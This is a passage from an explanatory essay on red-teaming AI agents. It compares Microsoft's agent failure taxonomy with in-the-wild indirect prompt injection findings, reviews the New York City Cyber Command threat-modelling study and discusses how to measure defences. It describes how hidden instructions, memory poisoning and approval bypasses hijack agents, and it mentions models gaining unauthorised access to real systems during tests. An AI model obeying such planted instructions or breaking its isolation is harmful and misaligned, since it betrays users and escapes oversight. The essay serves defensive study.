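| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have | Close to agent impersonation |
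| Visual attack | An agent that operates a screen reads instructions that people don't notice | No meaningful precedent |
| Session contamination | Early false information biases later steps in the same session | Close to memory poisoning |
| Plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools | Updates function compromise |
| Disclosure of the agent's design | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | No entry of its own |

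Microsoft itself makes the links to agent compromise and function compromise, but the comparisons with impersonation and memory poisoning are based on the wording of the two lists. On this reading, four of the seven additions refine or extend an older entry, and three fill gaps in the older list.

The gaps have different causes. The team missed visual attacks mainly because agents that operate screens had not yet moved from research into products. Disclosure was a known problem that became more serious, because an agent that reveals its instructions helps an attacker plan the next step, while a chatbot that does so mostly embarrasses its maker. Whenever a system gains an ability, a red team can look for more cases like this by reviewing the flaws it once dismissed as harmless. For example, revealing the mail assistant's tool names would have mattered little when it could only write summaries.

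Microsoft also says that the tests falsified some of its predictions, but its announcement doesn't list them, so other teams can't use them to drop scenarios from their own lists. It is also unclear what "falsified" means here, because the 2025 entries describe failures that *could* happen, with no dates or probabilities, and a year without seeing one doesn't prove it wrong. The mail assistant's company could write predictions that are easier to check, such as "By next June, an outsider will have sent the assistant hidden instructions that try to make it send a file."

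The confirmations also have a weakness, because the same red team wrote the list, chose the attacks and reported the results, and testers who expect prompt injection will try it. Microsoft's statement that its testers bypassed approval "at very high frequency" describes what skilled testers achieved, but criminals may prefer other attacks.

### What real attackers have tried

Google researchers looked for evidence of real indirect prompt injection attacks by searching an archive of crawled public web pages for known patterns. They then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. According to SecurityWeek, they found harmless pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, attempts to influence search results, helpful guidance for AI systems and some malicious attacks.

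Hidden instructions are real, but many of the people who write them aren't attackers in the usual sense. A monitoring rule that flags any text addressed to an AI system will therefore flag pranks as well as attacks.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says that the archive Google searched covers 2 to 3 billion pages a month, but that Google focused on static websites and left out social media. A search for known patterns will miss new wording, and nobody can search private mailboxes in the same way. Finding an instruction on a web page also doesn't show that any agent has obeyed it.

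*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports prompt injection on live websites. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises the findings, which include 22 ways of constructing the hostile text and one page with 24 separate attempts. Among other goals, attackers tried to manipulate search results, destroy data and make unauthorised transactions. One tried to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, which Unit 42 says is the first such case it has observed.

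A red team that thinks only about assistants could easily miss that last attack. Working backward from harm would help if the team asked which company decisions an AI system makes and who would pay to change them.

Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report covers the year to June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, it describes attackers as "beginning to explore" ways to exploit the agents that companies run. Microsoft also gives a breakdown of attack activity against AI systems on Azure, its cloud service:

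| Kind of attack | Share of observed activity |
|---|---|
| Malicious links inserted through the output of models and tools | 52% |
| Jailbreaks and other attempts to get past safety measures | 16% |
| Abuse of tools and agents | 12% |
| Abuse of identities and passwords | 10% |

The largest category closely resembles Bullwinkel and colleagues' example of a mail assistant that displays a scammer's link. The theft of the price calculation would probably count as tool abuse, a much smaller category. A scammer's link is less interesting to write about than the theft but seems more likely to happen, so the company should check that it has a scenario in which the morning's summary links to a fake login page.

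These percentages cover attempts that Microsoft observed over 90 days, so they depend on what its detectors recognise. They don't measure how many attacks succeeded. Memory poisoning and bypassing approval, two of the failures that Microsoft's own red team exploited most, have no separate figures, so the percentages can't be used to check the red team's emphasis on them.

A prediction can also come true without helping anybody. The 2025 taxonomy listed insufficient isolation as a failure, and Bryan and colleagues warned that an agent might affect things outside its intended environment even when nobody meant any harm. That general warning fits the break-ins during AI companies' security tests in 2026, but it didn't prevent them. A more specific scenario, such as "the isolation has a gap, and the model can't find its intended target", might have helped, because the obvious next step would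 have been to test the connection.

### The New York study

It is harder to tell whether preparation reduces harm, but one field study, *The Battle for New York*, followed people from imagining threats to stopping attacks. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The study concerned ordinary computer systems, not AI. Of the Command's 67 employees, 25 completed the study, and none of them had applied threat modelling before.

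They learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. Each person states an objective and finds the asset it most depends on. They list what that asset must do and what it needs, then ask what could cause each need to fail and who could exploit the failure. Finally, they plan defences. If the bids team at the mail assistant's company tried this, it might choose the price calculation file as its central asset. That file needs correct folder permissions, which would be wrong if somebody changed jobs and kept their old access.

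The training took about two hours. Participants attended a one-hour class, where they practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own jobs. They took 37 minutes on average to produce a defence plan.

Together they proposed 147 defences. They judged that 33 percent were new, 31 percent improved on the city's existing defences, and 36 percent were already in place. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. One of the weaker plans offered advice such as "Better change control", which is vague in the same way as some red-team scenarios.

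New York adopted eight categories of defence from these plans, and Stevens and colleagues measured the results of three of them over 120 days:

| Defence | Result | What might have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| A second login check for 80 accounts | It stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts | The attackers would probably have got in |
| 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring | They revealed 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical | Some attempts might have succeeded, but nobody knows how many |
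| A 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to find flaws | It found three unknown flaws in a public web server | An attacker might have found them, or nobody might have |

The five accounts are the strongest evidence, though the smallest security success, because the attackers failed at the second check, which the city had added as a result of the study. Attackers also tried two other privileged accounts, but a password lockout stopped them, so Stevens and colleagues rightly don't credit the training with protecting those accounts.

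The engineer in charge of the sensors said that all 541 intrusion attempts could have led to successful attacks or loss of service, but "could have" can mean anything from a remote chance to a likely one. There is also no earlier figure for comparison, because nobody had monitored those machines before.

The study had no comparison group, and the most successful defences were ordinary. An expert with a standard checklist might also have recommended a second login check. Stevens and colleagues reply that New York already followed the applicable standards and still hadn't introduced these defences. That is fair, but it doesn't show that threat modelling was the only way to identify them.

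Follow-up may have mattered as much as the method. A week after the individual sessions, six participants listed urgent priorities on a meeting-room wall and worked through them in two-week periods. Leaders later made this practice permanent. The same two hours of training might have achieved much less at an organisation that didn't act on the plans. The participants were also volunteers, and four of those who hadn't adopted the method after 30 days said they were too busy.

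The results seem most relevant to AI defences that work much like New York's measures, such as narrower permissions, better records and approval requests triggered by ordinary code. A second login check stops an attacker who has only a password, whereas training a model to resist hidden instructions just makes an attack less likely to work. The New York study provides little evidence of how much that kind of defence would help.

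### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) argue that AI red teaming often has vague aims and that it is unclear which decisions its results inform. They warn that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer, though they don't reject the practice itself.

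Readers can check this criticism against what companies have since disclosed by looking in each disclosure for what the company tested and what it changed as a result.

| Disclosure | What the company reported | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini (2025) | Success rates for hidden instructions in mail and calendar events, before and after training | It trained the model to resist them |
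| OpenAI's tests of Atlas (2025) | Examples of successful attacks, without success rates before and after the update | It released a newly trained agent |
| Anthropic's review of its security tests (2026) | Six runs with unauthorised access to real systems, out of 141,006 | It introduced stricter rules for isolation and monitoring |
| Microsoft's transparency report (2026) | About 2,500 evaluations before release and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses | It added threat modelling for agents to its internal standard |

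The Gemini tests are a good counterexample to the criticism because they had a defined attacker and a measurable goal, and Google DeepMind published results unflattering to the improved model. OpenAI published no such figures, but its tests had a clear consequence.

The figures from Microsoft's transparency report, which appear in Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft refuerza su modelo de gobernanza*, are closer to what Feffer and colleagues had in mind, since they measure only activity. The 2,500 evaluations might have changed many products or none. To judge their effect, a reader would need to know how many releases Microsoft altered, delayed or cancelled. Infobae's *Microsoft ajusta sus reglas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a more substantial result. Microsoft's revised standard sets separate duties for model developers, platform providers and application deployers, and deployers must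 also monitor their systems after release. But outsiders can't tell from a standard how well people follow it.

Anthropic's case differs from the others because the company changed its rules only after its models had entered other organisations' systems. This was a serious failure, but a failed check is not necessarily theatre, meaning a check whose result nobody would have acted on.

A company can guard against that by deciding in advance what result would change its plans. For instance, before testing the mail assistant, managers could agree not to let it send mail to outsiders if the fake price calculation leaks even once in 60 attempts. If they can't name any result that would make them delay the launch, they are probably running the test for reassurance.

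### Why the benefit is hard to measure

Some defences record the attacks they stop, as New York's second login check did, but others don't. If the company moves its price calculations out of the shared folder, a fraudster may look around, find nothing and leave, and nobody will know that the move prevented a theft.

Better monitoring can make security look worse. New York's new sensors revealed 541 intrusion attempts on machines where the city had previously seen none. A manager who compared only the number of incidents recorded before and after would conclude that the programme had failed.

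Serious incidents are also rare, so a quiet period is weak evidence that preparation worked. Suppose companies like this one suffer a theft through their assistant once every ten years on average, and good preparation halves that rate. A company that does nothing then has about a 61 percent chance of going five years without a theft, compared with about 78 percent for one that prepares well. These chances are too close for a single company to learn much from five quiet years.

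A comparison between companies would need about 470 company-years in each group, such as 94 companies with preparation and 94 without, followed for five years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Companies that prepare well probably also differ in other ways, such as having more security staff, so researchers would have to assign the preparation at random to be confident that it caused the difference.

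The assistant's supplier is in a much better position because it serves many customers. Suppose it sees four hijacked sessions a day and wants to test a new control. It could give the control to a randomly chosen half of its customers a month before the rest. Over 30 days, it would expect about 60 hijacked sessions in the group without the control and, if the control stopped half of the hijackings, about 30 in the group with it. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large if the sessions were independent. The supplier would have to detect hijacking equally well in both groups, and it shouldn't delay an urgent fix to run the experiment. But suppliers often release changes gradually anyway, so choosing the order at random would add little work.

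Self-reporting makes all of this harder to judge. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decide which of their results to publish, and even the New York study had a co-author from the Command and relied on its leaders to assess the plans. These insiders had knowledge that outsiders lacked, so excluding them would have made the study worse. It would help more if companies decided what to measure before they knew the results and let an outsider see the records.

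### Records that show whether the work is useful

A company can't prove how many thefts it has prevented, but it can check whether each part of the process is working. After a year, the mail assistant's company might have these invented results:

| Record | Result | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks that led to a verified change | 5 of 7 | Someone other than the person who made the change should repeat the attack |
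| Median time from finding to verified change | 40 days | The two unfixed attacks have no end date and can drop out of the figure |
| Changes that still worked six months later | 4 of 5 | The test should include new variants of the attack |
| Unannounced replays in which the blue team took the right action | 6 of 9 | An alert that nobody acted on counts as a failure |
| Real incidents that no scenario covered | 3 of 8 | Vague scenarios can appear to cover everything |
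| AI agents in use that the red team hasn't examined | 3 of 5 | The company may have agents that it doesn't know about |

The first row is a better guide than the number of scenarios written or attacks attempted, because a team can raise those numbers without making anything safer. The second row shows how long the company stays exposed. Mondaq reports that Microsoft puts the median time between discovering a vulnerability and having a usable attack at well under 24 hours. Hiding instructions in an email takes even less preparation, so 40 days is a long time to leave a known attack path open.

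For the fifth row, a scenario should count as covering an incident only if it predates the incident and describes the same kind of attacker, entry point and harm. Otherwise, a scenario as vague as "someone could misuse the assistant" would cover almost any incident. The incidents should include accidental leaks and attacks that failed by luck.

A percentage based on only eight incidents is too imprecise to be very useful. The 95 percent confidence interval for 3 of 8 runs from about 9 to 76 percent, so a change to 2 of 8 next year could easily be chance. The details of the incidents are more useful. If two of the three that no scenario covered began with a calendar invitation, the red team should start its next scenarios there.

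The last row depends on a complete list of agents, which many companies may not have. Mondaq describes Microsoft's concern that agents are multiplying faster than organisations can track them, and that they keep their access after their job has ended. A red team can report excellent results for the mail assistant while a forgotten purchasing agent still has permission to open the bids folder.

The team should also record how likely it thought each attack was. If it gave 20 scenarios a 10 percent chance each of an attempt within the year, attackers should have tried about two. If they tried none, the team may have overestimated the threat. But if attempts are independent, there is about a 12 percent chance of seeing none even when every estimate is right. The team may also have missed attempts, so somebody should check the monitoring before removing any scenario from the list.
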